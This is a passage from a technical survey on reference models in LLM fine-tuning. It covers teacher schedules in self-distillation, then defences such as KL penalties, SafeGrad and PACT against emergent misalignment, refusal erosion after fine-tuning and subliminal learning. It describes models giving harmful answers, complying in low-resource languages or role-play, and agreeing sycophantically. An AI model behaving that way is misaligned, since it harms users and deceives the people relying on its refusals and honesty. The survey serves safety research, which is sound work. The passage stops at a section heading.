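Training can become unstable even when a program checks the answers. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight mathematics model with DAPO until its accuracy on new competition problems began to fall, although its training reward was still rising. They then resumed training from the best checkpoint, using it as the reference. A penalty weight β of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 only delayed the decline. A weight of 1 prevented the decline but also stopped all improvement. When they used the original base model as the reference, accuracy fell rapidly.

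They attribute this to the direction of the KL, since the reverse KL barely penalises a policy for dropping solutions that the reference would give. Their remedy is to include a correct response from the reference in each group and compute the loss as if the whole group came from a mixture of the two policies. Solutions that the policy has nearly stopped producing therefore still appear in training, and accuracy kept rising. These results seem to conflict with NVIDIA's success after a single refresh, but the models and data differed and NVIDIA also reset the optimizer, so it's hard to say what made the difference.

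Open training recipes have not converged on one approach:

| Recipe | Reference | β |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | refreshed periodically | 0.001 |
| ProRL | refreshed when validation scores fall or level off | 0.0001 |
| Kimi K1.5 and K2 | the latest policy, inside the main loss | no separate penalty |
| DAPO, GLM-4.5, OLMo | none | 0 |

The Kimi models are hard to classify. Lambert counts K2 among those with no KL penalty towards a reference, while Huang and colleagues treat its method as a form of refreshing. Both descriptions fit the loss, which has the form

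(β·log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) − (r(y) − r̄))²

Here πₜ is the policy at the start of the current round of training and r̄ is its average reward on the prompt. The loss ties the change in each response's log-probability to its reward divided by β, so a larger β keeps the new policy closer to πₜ without a separate KL term. At the end of the round, the new policy becomes the next πₜ.

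## Language models taught by copies of themselves

In RL fine-tuning, the reward determines which way the policy moves, and the reference model only limits how far. In on-policy self-distillation, a single copy of the model, held fixed in the loss, does both. The model being trained, called the student, writes a response to a prompt. The copy, called the teacher, has extra information in its prompt, such as a worked example or an error message, and computes its own probabilities for each token of the student's response. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student learns to respond as if it had the extra information.

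### A held side that carries the signal

For a prompt x, extra information c and a response y from the student, the loss is

Σ KL(π(· | x, y₋) ‖ sg(π′(· | x, c, y₋)))

where the sum runs over the tokens of the response, y₋ is the part of the response before the current token, π is the student and π′ is the teacher. The teacher's weights can be the student's live weights, a refreshed copy, an EMA copy or a frozen one.

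*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version called SDPO. The teacher's prompt includes a correct solution from another of the student's attempts at the same problem or, if no attempt succeeded, feedback such as a runtime error. In one example, the task is to write a function that returns all numbers up to n. The student's code includes n itself, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With that sentence in its prompt, Qwen3-8B gives lower probabilities to the tokens that set the end of the range and leaves most of the others almost unchanged. The teacher doesn't write a new response, so this adds only one more pass through the model.

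Without the stop-gradient, training could also lower the loss by making the teacher ignore c and match the student. The teacher's output should be treated as fixed because the teacher has more information, as with Dreamer's inferred state.

The gradient multiplies each token's ∇log π by log(π/π′), as a token-level KL penalty does. In self-distillation this log-ratio is nonzero from the first step, because only the teacher's prompt contains c, whereas in RL fine-tuning it is zero until the reward has moved the policy away from its reference. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the token has an advantage of log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92, and training makes it more likely. GRPO would give every token in the response the same advantage.

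In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use an expert's demonstration as the teacher's extra information and call the method SDFT. They treat log π′(y | x, c) − log π(y | x) as an implicit reward. When RL fine-tuning uses this reward, with β = 1 and the current student as the reference, the optimal policy is the teacher, so the teacher has to be worth copying. In a test of choosing the right software tool, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights solved 42 per cent of the problems without a demonstration and all of them with one in its prompt. The prompted model also stayed fairly close to its usual behaviour, with a KL divergence of 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations.

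SDFT can also teach facts. After training on articles about natural disasters in 2025, the student gave fully correct answers to 89 per cent of questions about them, compared with 80 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that used the facts only indirectly, the scores were 98 per cent and 80 per cent respectively.

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same loss to information that many prompts share, such as a long system prompt or a model's own notes on earlier problems. After training, the student no longer needs that text in its prompt.

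Choosing a schedule for the teacher's weights is riskier here than it was for the refreshed KL references of the last section. If a KL reference gets worse, the reward can still pull the policy in a useful direction, but nothing else in the loss corrects a self-teacher that gets worse.

### One dose of the extra information, or many

A moving teacher can take the student further than a frozen one. Suppose the student shows some behaviour in 20 per cent of cases, and the extra information multiplies the odds by four, so the teacher shows it in 50 per cent. With a frozen teacher, the student climbs to 50 per cent and stops. If the programmer then refreshes the teacher with the student's weights, the new copy starts from even odds and the extra information multiplies them by four again, which raises the target to 80 per cent. Another refresh, once the student reaches 80 per cent, raises it to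 94. With live weights the target is always ahead of the student, as in the example where training moved w towards 2w. An EMA teacher produces the same movement more slowly.

A moving teacher therefore lets the student overtake the original teacher. But it also compounds every change the extra information causes, including unwanted side effects.

In practice, the effect of c should shrink once the student has learned what c contains, so the growth need not continue forever. A frozen teacher doesn't strictly limit the student's performance either. Before training, SDPO's teacher solved 42.5 per cent of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench v6, yet a student trained towards a frozen teacher reached 48.8 per cent, presumably because the teacher's prompt contains the student's own correct solutions, which keep improving even though the teacher's weights stay fixed.

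### Four schedules on one chemistry task

Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should the Teacher Move?*, compared teacher schedules while changing little else. They trained Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice chemistry questions, 1,890 for training and 210 for testing, with SDPO's kind of extra information. Their loss replaces the KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL of the student and of the teacher from the midpoint between them. After 100 steps, the results were as follows:

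| Teacher's weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| refreshed every step | no score, run stopped at step 16 |
| refreshed every 2 steps | 22.5% |
| refreshed every 3 to 20 steps | 59.6% to 67.3% |
| refreshed every 50 steps | 75.5% |
| never refreshed | 69.7% |
| EMA, ρ = 0.9 | 64.5% |
| EMA, ρ = 0.96 | 71.3% |

With the teacher refreshed at every step, training had failed by step 10, when response length passed 8,000 tokens. With a refresh every two steps, the average response jumped from about 2,600 to 6,700 tokens just after step 87. Guo and colleagues call this reference collapse. A teacher with almost the same weights as the student doesn't preserve the student's earlier behavior, so it can't pull the student back towards it. The teacher's extra information still separates the two, but it has no bearing on a habit such as writing ever longer responses, which the teacher acquires as fast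 as the student.

The EMA teacher with ρ = 0.96 and the teacher refreshed every 50 steps have the same average age, about 24 steps, but the refreshed one did better. Guo and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from keeping the teacher fixed for a period, rather than from its age. The sweep supports this only in part, because accuracy doesn't rise steadily as the interval grows from 3 to 20 steps, and the run is so short that the 50-step schedule refreshes its teacher only once before the final step.

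Runs of 300 steps changed the ranking:

| Teacher's weights | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| refreshed every 50 steps | 74.4% | 0% |
| EMA, ρ = 0.96 | 79.8% | 71.3% |
| frozen from the start | 73.8% | 72.5% |
| frozen from step 100 | 76.8% | 76.5% |
| refreshed only after progress | 80.9% | 80.6% |

The schedule that had performed best in the short comparison collapsed at step 189. Guo and colleagues blame the refresh at step 150, when the student's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its next-token probabilities, was about 0.98, against an average of 0.54 for the run. The refresh made the teacher a full copy of the student in this unsettled state, and training then pushed the student towards that copy until its responses became repetitive. Later refreshes copied the collapsed student, so the run never recovered.

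The timing casts some doubt on this explanation, because the student reached its best accuracy at step 187, long after the refresh that supposedly ruined the teacher. The collapse itself happened in all three chemistry runs, between steps 189 and 230, and in all three biology runs, between steps 120 and 170.

The EMA teacher failed more gradually. Each update does little damage on its own but adds some of the student's drift to the teacher, which never stays fixed long enough to counteract that drift. Entropy rose from about 0.7 to 3.0 over the run, while accuracy fell from its peak. By the end, the student performed no better than one trained with a frozen teacher.

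The best schedule refreshes the teacher only when three conditions hold. At least 30 steps must have passed since the last refresh. The average reward over the last five steps, where a program scores each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, must be more than 0.05 above its level at that refresh. The longest response must be less than 3.2 times the average length, because a few runaway responses often precede a general breakdown.

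On chemistry, the teacher was refreshed at steps 45, 85 and 130. The next refresh required a reward above 0.894, which the student never reached, so the teacher stayed frozen for the rest of training. Accuracy rose from 75.2 to 80.6 per cent over those 170 steps.

Removing the reward condition made the run collapse at step 218. This is the best evidence that badly timed copies cause the damage, since the other two conditions still applied. Without the 30-step minimum, the teacher moved 12 times and final accuracy was 73.1 per cent. Without the length condition, final accuracy was 77.1 per cent.

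With the same settings, the method also scored highest on three other tasks, with 48.5 per cent on biology, 70.3 on physics and 53.6 on tool use, compared with 47.1, 66.0 and 48.1 for the EMA teacher. The biology test has only 50 questions, so the gap there means little. Training with a refresh every 50 steps did not collapse on physics or tool use, though accuracy on tool use fell from 61.2 to 46.7 per cent.

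### Where other studies disagree

Nobody recommends a teacher with live weights. In SDPO's programming test, the model trained with one reached 36.1 per cent before training diverged, compared with 48.8 with a frozen teacher. Ye and colleagues found a larger gap in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where the model scored 18.8 per cent with a live teacher and 53.9 with a frozen one. On medical questions, the scores were 50.0 and 56.8. Researchers disagree about whether a slowly moving teacher is better than a frozen one.

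SDFT uses an EMA teacher by default, much as BYOL does for images. Hübotter and colleagues also prefer a teacher that moves a little. Their EMA teacher with ρ = 0.99 reached 49.3 per cent, and a teacher that mixes the current weights with the initial ones reached 50.6. These are small gains over 48.8, with standard errors between 0.3 and 0.9 points. The averages over the whole run separate the methods more clearly (45.3 and 45.6 against 44.4).

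*It Takes Two* (2026) reports a larger gain on a privacy task, in which an assistant with access to personal details must complete a request without revealing any detail the request doesn't need. The method trains the student towards two teachers. One teacher's prompt explains why certain details are necessary, and the other's explains why the rest should stay private. Before training, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights met both requirements in 36.2 per cent of cases. Training raised this to 55.3 per cent with EMA teachers, but only to 47.1 per cent without the EMA updates. The paper's explanation is that fixed teachers become outdated as the student improves.

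*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in mathematics. On a set of fairly hard problems, a reasoning model with 7 billion weights, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, averaged 13,054 tokens per response and 182.5 words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check". With the full solution in its prompt, the averages fell to 1,873 tokens and 8.8 such words. A model given the solution has no need to express doubt or check its work, but a student trained to copy its confidence has no solution to rely on at test time. Even with a frozen teacher, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems fell by about 40 per cent.

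An EMA teacher with ρ = 0.95 made responses even shorter and accuracy fall further. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which the student becomes more confident, its weights are averaged into the teacher, and the teacher, which also has the solution, becomes more confident too. To test whether losing expressions of doubt hurts accuracy, they penalised those words during ordinary GRPO training. Accuracy fell there too, though by less.

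Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, also favour a frozen teacher. Language models often refuse a harmful request in English but comply when the same request comes in a language with less training data, such as Javanese. Here the teacher's prompt adds the English version of the request and an instruction to reason in English before answering in the other language. The student gets only the original request and learns to match the safer response. They trained Qwen3-8B on four languages and tested it on ten:

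| Teacher's weights | Successful attacks, MultiJail | Successful attacks, PKU-SafeRLHF | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 21.7% | 22.1% | 64.7% |
| frozen | 10.0% | 7.6% | 66.8% |
| EMA, ρ = 0.99 | 12.0% | 6.7% | 65.6% |
| EMA, ρ = 0.98 | 14.7% | 6.7% | 64.6% |
| EMA, ρ = 0.95 | 35.5% | 22.2% | 58.5% |

Training with the fastest EMA teacher made the model less safe on MultiJail than it was before training. Qin and colleagues suggest that the student's weights corrupt the English safeguards the method tries to pass on. They count unusable responses as well as harmful ones as successful attacks, and the model's general knowledge also dropped, so some of the increase in successful attacks may come from incoherent responses. The evidence is mixed at ρ = 0.99, where the moving teacher did slightly better on the second benchmark.

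*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains on mathematics and reports the average score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. Periodic refreshes of the teacher scored highest. The untrained model scored 67.4 per cent, a frozen teacher gave 71.9, and a full refresh every 10 steps gave 72.9. An EMA teacher with ρ = 0.95 gave only 65.3.

A further experiment changed how often the teacher moves while keeping how much it moves about the same. Updating the teacher at every step with ρ = 0.95 replaces about 40 per cent of its weights over 10 steps. Replacing 40 per cent all at once every 10 steps, and freezing the teacher in between, raised the average from 65.3 to 71.8. I find this clearer evidence for freezing the teacher between updates than the comparison of teachers of equal age, because little besides the timing changes. The proposed explanation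 is that the teacher supplies a target at every token, so small fluctuations in its weights affect training thousands of times per response.

Wang and colleagues raised accuracy on AIME problems from 32.7 to 56.4 per cent with a frozen teacher, which also seems to contradict Kim and colleagues. A likely reason is that Wang and colleagues leave the model's chain of thought out of the loss in their standard runs, so the student is under much less pressure to imitate the reasoning of a teacher that already has the answer. When they included it, results got worse in mathematics and science but improved in tool use, where the reasoning is short.

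The studies also disagree about forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on three skills in turn with SDFT, and it kept the earlier skills. Wang and colleagues trained with SDPO on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. The fast EMA teacher collapsed after the third stage. With a frozen teacher the model did not collapse, but its mathematics score fell from 56.4 to 34.4 per cent and its tool-use score fell to 9.9 per cent. GRPO ended above the untrained model in every category. Part of the difference may be that SDFT's teacher is given an expert's demonstration for each prompt, while SDPO's is mostly given the student's own attempts.

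### Does the starting model settle the question?

These results may differ because the best choice of teacher depends on whether the model already has the wanted behaviour before training. If it does, a frozen teacher can pass the behaviour on, and every update to the teacher risks damaging that behaviour. Otherwise, a frozen teacher can offer only a weak version, so the student needs a teacher that improves during training.

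| Study | Wanted behaviour | Present at the start? | Frozen teacher | EMA teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | refusing harmful requests | yes, in English | 10.0% of attacks succeed | 12.0% at ρ = 0.99, 35.5% at 0.95 |
| Kim and colleagues | checking one's own reasoning | yes, but the solution suppresses it | accuracy falls | accuracy falls further |
| *It Takes Two* | revealing only what is needed | weakly, in 36% of cases | 47.1% | 55.3% |
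| Hübotter and colleagues | solving programming problems | partly, 28% | 48.8% | 49.3% at ρ = 0.99 |
| Wang and colleagues | solving mathematics problems | partly, 33% on AIME | 56.4% on AIME | 34.4% on AIME at ρ = 0.95 |

The explanation fits the two studies of model behaviour well. Refusing harmful requests and protecting private details are similar behaviours, yet one improves more with a frozen teacher and the other with a moving one. The two cases differ in how well the model behaved at the start.

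The mathematics results require a change to the rule. The starting model checks its work carefully, but the teacher does this much less because its prompt contains the solution. Freezing the teacher limits this loss to one reduction but doesn't prevent it. Words of doubt made up 1.4 per cent of the model's tokens without the solution and 0.47 per cent with it, so the solution cut their odds to about a third. If it had the same effect on a refreshed teacher, the next target would be 0.16 per cent. Whether freezing preserves a behaviour therefore depends on whether the teacher shows it at the start, with the extra information in its prompt.

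The starting model explains only part of the split, because the studies also differ in how fast their EMA teachers move. The clearest harm comes at ρ = 0.95, where the teacher's weights are on average 19 steps old. At ρ = 0.99 they are on average 99 steps old, and the moving and frozen teachers perform similarly in both the programming and the safety tests. Among the EMA settings Wang and colleagues tried, including a frozen teacher, 0.99 gave the best overall results in mathematics, but the frozen teacher was best for tool use.

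The length of training matters too. In the chemistry experiments, the EMA teacher scored 71.3 per cent after 100 steps, compared with 69.7 per cent for the frozen one, but was slightly behind after 300. A developer who ran only the short test would have chosen the EMA teacher. A proper test would vary the starting model while keeping the task, the EMA rate and the number of steps the same, and no study has yet done this.

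Refreshing only after progress avoids having to choose in advance, but it depends on a reward that measures what the developer cares about. Kim and colleagues give an example where the reward might not do this. When they trained on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high scores on those problems and shortened responses by up to a factor of eight, while accuracy on unseen competition problems fell. A rule based only on training reward and unusually long responses could have triggered a refresh at that point, and the new teacher would have been more confident than the old one.

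## Keeping safety behaviour during fine-tuning with a reference model

The multilingual study used a frozen teacher to spread refusals that the model already gave in English, but most fine-tuning has nothing to do with safety. A company may fine-tune a chatbot to sort news stories or solve equations and expect it to still refuse harmful requests. A KL penalty towards the aligned starting model can protect those refusals well in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce given answers, but much depends on which prompts the penalty covers. There is less evidence that it works in RL.

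### Bad behaviour that spreads

Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples, and sometimes on harmless ones, can weaken a model's refusals, so that it complies with requests it used to decline. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from emergent misalignment, in which training on bad examples from one narrow field makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they trained models to answer ordinary programming requests with code containing hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers on other subjects, such as suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question.

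Researchers still disagree about why such narrow data has such broad effects, and the effect may be less robust than early work suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a few good examples seemed to undo the damage almost immediately, but differences in response length explained most of this. When the lengths were equalised, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

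### Five defences and four criteria

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for defences that a company could build into a fine-tuning service. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 5,400 examples of flawed code or subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They then asked the models open-ended questions on other subjects, and GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

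A good defence had to stop the narrow bad behaviour from spreading, keep answers coherent and let the model learn harmless tasks. It also had to let the model learn the narrow behaviour itself, because a customer's unusual task may be fairly harmless, and because this criterion shows whether a defence stops the spread or just stops learning.

The five defences were:

- a KL penalty towards the original model, computed on the fine-tuning data
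- a penalty on the squared distance between the two models' internal activations
- persona vectors, which add an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights have less reason to move that way themselves
- inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant
- interleaving, which mixes in 5 per cent of general instruction data. The best version selects examples that deliberately misaligned models predict much worse than the aligned model does, and leaves out refusals.

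The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over the four kinds of bad data. The last column is accuracy on a harmless task, arithmetic with swapped operators.

| Defence | Broad misalignment | Narrow misalignment | Incoherent answers | Swapped arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Activation distance | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% | 34.0% |
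| Persona vectors | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% | 35.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% | 35.6% |
| Selected interleaving | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% | 35.7% |

The KL penalty removed about 92 per cent of the broad misalignment and nearly all the incoherence, but also almost half of the narrow behaviour. In the larger model, it cut broad misalignment from 30.3 to 2.8 per cent.

These results use a penalty weight of 0.1. No other weight that Kaczér and colleagues tried kept broad misalignment low while preserving narrow misalignment. At 0.03, narrow misalignment stayed at 34.4 per cent, but broad misalignment was still 10.7 per cent. At 0.3, broad misalignment almost disappeared, but narrow misalignment fell to 4.5 per cent.

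The arithmetic task shows that the KL penalty can also hinder harmless learning. In its easiest altered version, plus means times and times means plus, so (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 8 instead of 10. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 per cent accuracy on this version, while the model with the KL penalty got nothing right. The penalty did no harm when the operators kept their usual meanings, or on questions in Faroese, where accuracy rose from 0 to 44.6 per cent with the penalty and to 41.6 per cent without it. Faroese was largely new to the model, but learning it didn't require unlearning anything. Most of these scores come from single runs.

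The printed loss doesn't fully explain the failure on swapped arithmetic. For a single token, the sum of the ordinary loss and β times the forward KL is lowest when the model's distribution is

(target + β·π₀)/(1 + β)

where the target puts all its probability on the right token. At β = 0.1, the right token gets at least 91 per cent, however unlikely it was before. With a reverse KL and a starting probability of one in a million, it would still get about 69 per cent. Training therefore probably stopped well short of the optimum, or the code scales the penalty differently from the formula.

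Soligo and colleagues (2026), as reported by Kaczér and colleagues, found that general misalignment is an easier solution than misalignment confined to one field, because it takes a smaller change in the weights and is more stable. They also found that a KL penalty suppresses the spread, but that misalignment generalises again after a little training without the penalty. If the general solution is easier to reach, the penalty has to stay on while the model trains on the bad data. A customer who can continue training elsewhere without the penalty could undo the protection.

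### Which prompts the penalty covers

A KL penalty computed on medical fine-tuning data can affect a model's answers to other prompts only indirectly, because all its answers depend on the same weights. Two models that give identical answers to every medical question in the data receive the same penalty, even if one is polite and honest about everything else and the other is malicious.

One of Kaczér and colleagues' variants of interleaving shows what happens when the comparison uses other prompts. They took ordinary harmless prompts, had the original model answer them, and mixed these answers into the training data. This is a sampled version of a forward KL penalty on those prompts, because

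E[−log π(y)] = KL(π₀‖π) + entropy of π₀

when the answers y come from the original model π₀, whose entropy training can't change. With 5 per cent of such data, broad misalignment in the smaller model fell to 2.4 per cent, while narrow misalignment stayed at 37.2. That is nearly as much protection as the KL penalty on the fine-tuning data gave, without its cost to narrow learning.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, give a theoretical reason for the difference. They analyse training that adds a loss on separate safety data, with weight β, to the loss on the new task. The loss in capability is at most

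β·Σ p(x)·KL(safe answers to x‖task answers to x)

where the sum runs over prompts x that occur in both datasets and p(x) is each prompt's share of the safety data. If the two sets have no prompts in common, the bound is zero. A penalty on the fine-tuning data is the opposite extreme, since every prompt is shared. The proof assumes that the model can fit both sets of answers exactly, so it ignores interference between prompts through shared weights.

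Their other main result is that safety suffers when the safety data differ from the model's original alignment data, which outsiders often can't obtain. They also studied keeping the weights close to their starting values, which needs no safety data but limited learning more. Their experiments used general instructions in place of refusals.

### A KL penalty on harmful requests

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) computes the KL on a small set of harmful requests with safe answers. If the gradient of the user's task opposes the gradient of the safety loss, it also removes the opposing part from the task gradient. For example, if the task gradient is (3, −1) and the safety gradient is (0, 1), the task gradient becomes (3, 0).

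They fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight Gemma model on 1,000 examples, most of them film reviews to label as positive or negative. Between 5 and 25 per cent of the examples were harmful requests with compliant answers. After ordinary training, the model gave unsafe answers to 49.4 per cent of harmful test prompts on average. Mixing in safety examples reduced this to 22.8 per cent, but worked less well as the share of harmful data grew. SafeGrad kept the rate at about 4 per cent whatever the share, while accuracy on the reviews fell only from 94.3 to 93.7 per cent.

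The KL term helped most when safety data were scarce. With only 10 safety examples, 4.6 per cent of answers were unsafe with the KL term, compared with 31.5 per cent when training only imitated the safe answers. A reference distribution gives a probability for every token that could come next, whereas an example answer gives only one token at each position. With 100 safety examples and 20 per cent harmful data, the gap was smaller (4.4 against 11.7 per cent).

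These comparisons always combine the KL term with the gradient change, so they don't show how well the KL term would work alone. The extra passes through the reference model also raise SafeGrad's memory use multiplied by running time to nearly four times that of ordinary fine-tuning.

### A frozen model with a compromised prompt

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) present PACT, a method that applies the KL term only to 50 "safety tokens" and uses no separate safety data. They find these tokens by comparing an aligned model with its unaligned base version on harmful requests. Alignment most raises the probability of tokens such as "I", "cannot" and "provide". Making the 50 tokens more likely in the base model reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 33.5 to 0.5 per cent. Making 50 random tokens more likely had almost no effect.

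They then trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to sort news stories, with 10 per cent harmful examples in the data. The table adds the parts of PACT one at a time:

| Training | Accuracy on news | Successful attacks, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| KL over all tokens | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| only safety tokens | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| more weight on the most important ones | 89.2% | 51.5% |
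| reference also predicts without the prompt | 88.7% | 10.5% |
| this correction fades later in the answer | 89.1% | 13.5% |

Choosing the tokens, which gives PACT its name, accounts for only 4 points of the improvement. Most of it comes from changing the reference model's input. When a training example pairs a harmful request with a compliant answer, the reference normally receives the request and the beginning of that answer. Even an aligned model is less likely to refuse given this input, so a frozen reference can still produce a bad target. PACT has the reference make a second prediction from the answer so far, without the request, and mixes the two predictions.

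The weak result in the second row also limits what one can conclude from Kaczér and colleagues' success with a similar penalty. They measured how much bad behaviour spread to open-ended questions, whereas HarmBench consists of explicit harmful requests. A penalty on the fine-tuning data may prevent that spread and still leave refusals badly damaged. The two studies also used different data and penalty strengths, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

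When the news data contained no harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the attack rate, which rose from 7 to 8 per cent. In this case, PACT's extra protection lowered accuracy by 2.3 points and brought little benefit.

### When to penalise, and in which layers

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, vary the penalty over time. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to the trait. For example, they told a teacher to love a particular animal, had it write solutions to school mathematics problems, and removed any solution that mentioned the animal. Students trained on the remaining solutions still became more likely to name that animal as their favourite.

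Liminal training keeps a KL penalty at full strength for the first of three passes through the data and then lowers it steadily to zero. Averaged over five models, the probability of naming the animal rose by 0.9 percentage points instead of 3.3. The gain in mathematics was 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 without the penalty. Penalising only the first pass also worked well. Penalising only the last pass, or raising the penalty gradually, worked less well than keeping it constant.

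This seems to conflict with Soligo and colleagues' finding, because liminal training has almost no penalty in its last steps. A likely reason is that, once the student has learned the task, the mathematics solutions only weakly train it to prefer the animal. In emergent misalignment, the data train bad behaviour directly, and training pushes the model back towards that behaviour as soon as the penalty ends. A decaying penalty that prevents a preference for dragons may therefore fail to preserve refusals, which the paper did not test.

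Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, constrain part of the model's internal activity instead of its outputs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 harmless examples of long reasoning. Afterwards, the 3-billion-weight model fulfilled 20.3 per cent of harmful requests, up from 10.0 per cent, and the 7-billion-weight model fulfilled 25.3 per cent, up from 13.3 per cent. They did not find the same pattern in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model or in two small models from other families. Simple classifiers could still tell harmful from harmless requests with 98 per cent accuracy from the affected models' activations, so these models still represented the difference even though they acted on it less often.

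The penalty applies to movement along the direction in each layer that separates refusing from complying. In the 7-billion-weight model, penalising five layers brought the harmful rate down to 11.3 per cent. In the smaller model, penalising seven layers stopped movement in those layers, but refusals did not recover because later layers still drifted. Penalising 14 layers brought the rate back to 10.0 per cent. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions was lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, by 2.7 points in the smaller model and 4.4 points in the larger one.

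### The price of a KL penalty in RL

All the results so far on refusals, emergent misalignment and hidden traits come from supervised training. In RL, the policy writes its own responses, so the reference never continues a harmful answer that someone else supplied. But the KL penalty still covers only the training prompts. If those are all mathematics problems, it doesn't measure whether the policy would still refuse harmful requests.

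Kaczér and colleagues' RL experiments measured only mathematics accuracy and the training reward. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 1,000 school problems. Without a KL penalty, accuracy rose from 66.3 to 90.7 per cent. It reached 87.7 per cent with β = 0.1 and 78.3 per cent with β = 0.3, but fell to 61.3 per cent with β = 1, below the starting point. The runs show how much the penalty reduces accuracy gains in RL, but not whether it preserves safety behaviour. Persona vectors, one of the best defences in supervised training, either prevented learning or lowered accuracy to 38.3 per cent. Interleaving 20 per cent of supervised instruction data did not reduce accuracy, which reached 93.7 per cent.

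A proper test would train the same policy on the same prompts with and without the penalty, and compare its refusals before and after training. Neither these experiments nor the main study of forgetting in RL makes that comparison.

### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that RL may not need a penalty to preserve old skills. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO. The GRPO runs rewarded only correct answers and used no KL penalty. RL left scores on general benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, programming and instruction following nearly unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered them for the same gain on the new task. They found the same contrast in a robot control model.

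The forward KL between the original and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted forgetting. It explained 71 per cent of the variation among the language models. In a small image network that first learned digits and clothing and then trained only on digits, the forward KL explained 96 per cent and the reverse KL 93 per cent, while measures of how far the weights moved explained 34 to 58 per cent.

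Suppose the original model gives a short correct answer 20 per cent of the time, a long correct answer 5 per cent and a wrong answer 75 per cent. The closest policy by reverse KL that is always right keeps the short and long correct answers in their old proportions, 80 to 20, and is ln 4, or 1.4 nats, from the original. Supervised training on long answers alone would also produce a policy that is always right, but it would be ln 20, or 3.0 nats, away, because supervised training moves the model towards whatever the dataset contains. RL instead reinforces whichever correct answers the model already gives.

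Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy gradient training ends at the closest such policy. Plain REINFORCE with a separate logit for each answer would not quite end there, because it raises the probability of the more common correct answer faster. In the example, the resulting policy's distance could reach at most 1.6 nats, still well below 3.0.

Further experiments support the idea that the distance matters more than the algorithm. In the image network, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the KL forgot even less than RL. Supervised training on an RL model's outputs matched RL. A method that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while one that used correct and incorrect answers from other sources behaved like supervised training. This counts against the explanation by Lai and colleagues (2025) that RL forgets less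 because it learns from mistakes.

On-policy training can still cause forgetting, as it did in Diplomacy self-play without a penalty, in self-distillation on several skills in turn, and in GRPO with a language model as the judge. These cases suggest that avoiding forgetting depends on a reliable reward and a fairly short path from the original policy. Shenfeld and colleagues note that they tested only moderate-sized models and no RL methods that reuse old data.

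We also don't know whether the rule extends to safety. In Kaczér and colleagues' supervised experiments, models trained with selected interleaving learned the narrow bad behaviour about as fully as models trained without protection (36.3 against 35.7 per cent), so both had presumably moved about equally far on the fine-tuning prompts. Yet broad misalignment was 1.0 per cent with interleaving and 18.8 per cent without protection. They didn't measure the KL, but it seems that models can move a similar distance on the new task and still behave very differently elsewhere. They also cite work that found emergent misalignment after RL, so learning from its own responses doesn't make a model immune.

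## Training a model to match its own answers to clean prompts

Many models refuse a harmful request when someone asks plainly but comply when the same request comes inside a role-play. Many also answer a factual question correctly until the user suggests a wrong answer, and then agree with the user, which is called sycophancy. Consistency training uses the model's answer to the plain, or clean, prompt as the target for its answer to the wrapped prompt, which adds the role-play or the suggestion. Because this extra text is misleading, the held copy is given less context than the student, whereas in self-distillation it is given more.

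### Which answer should move

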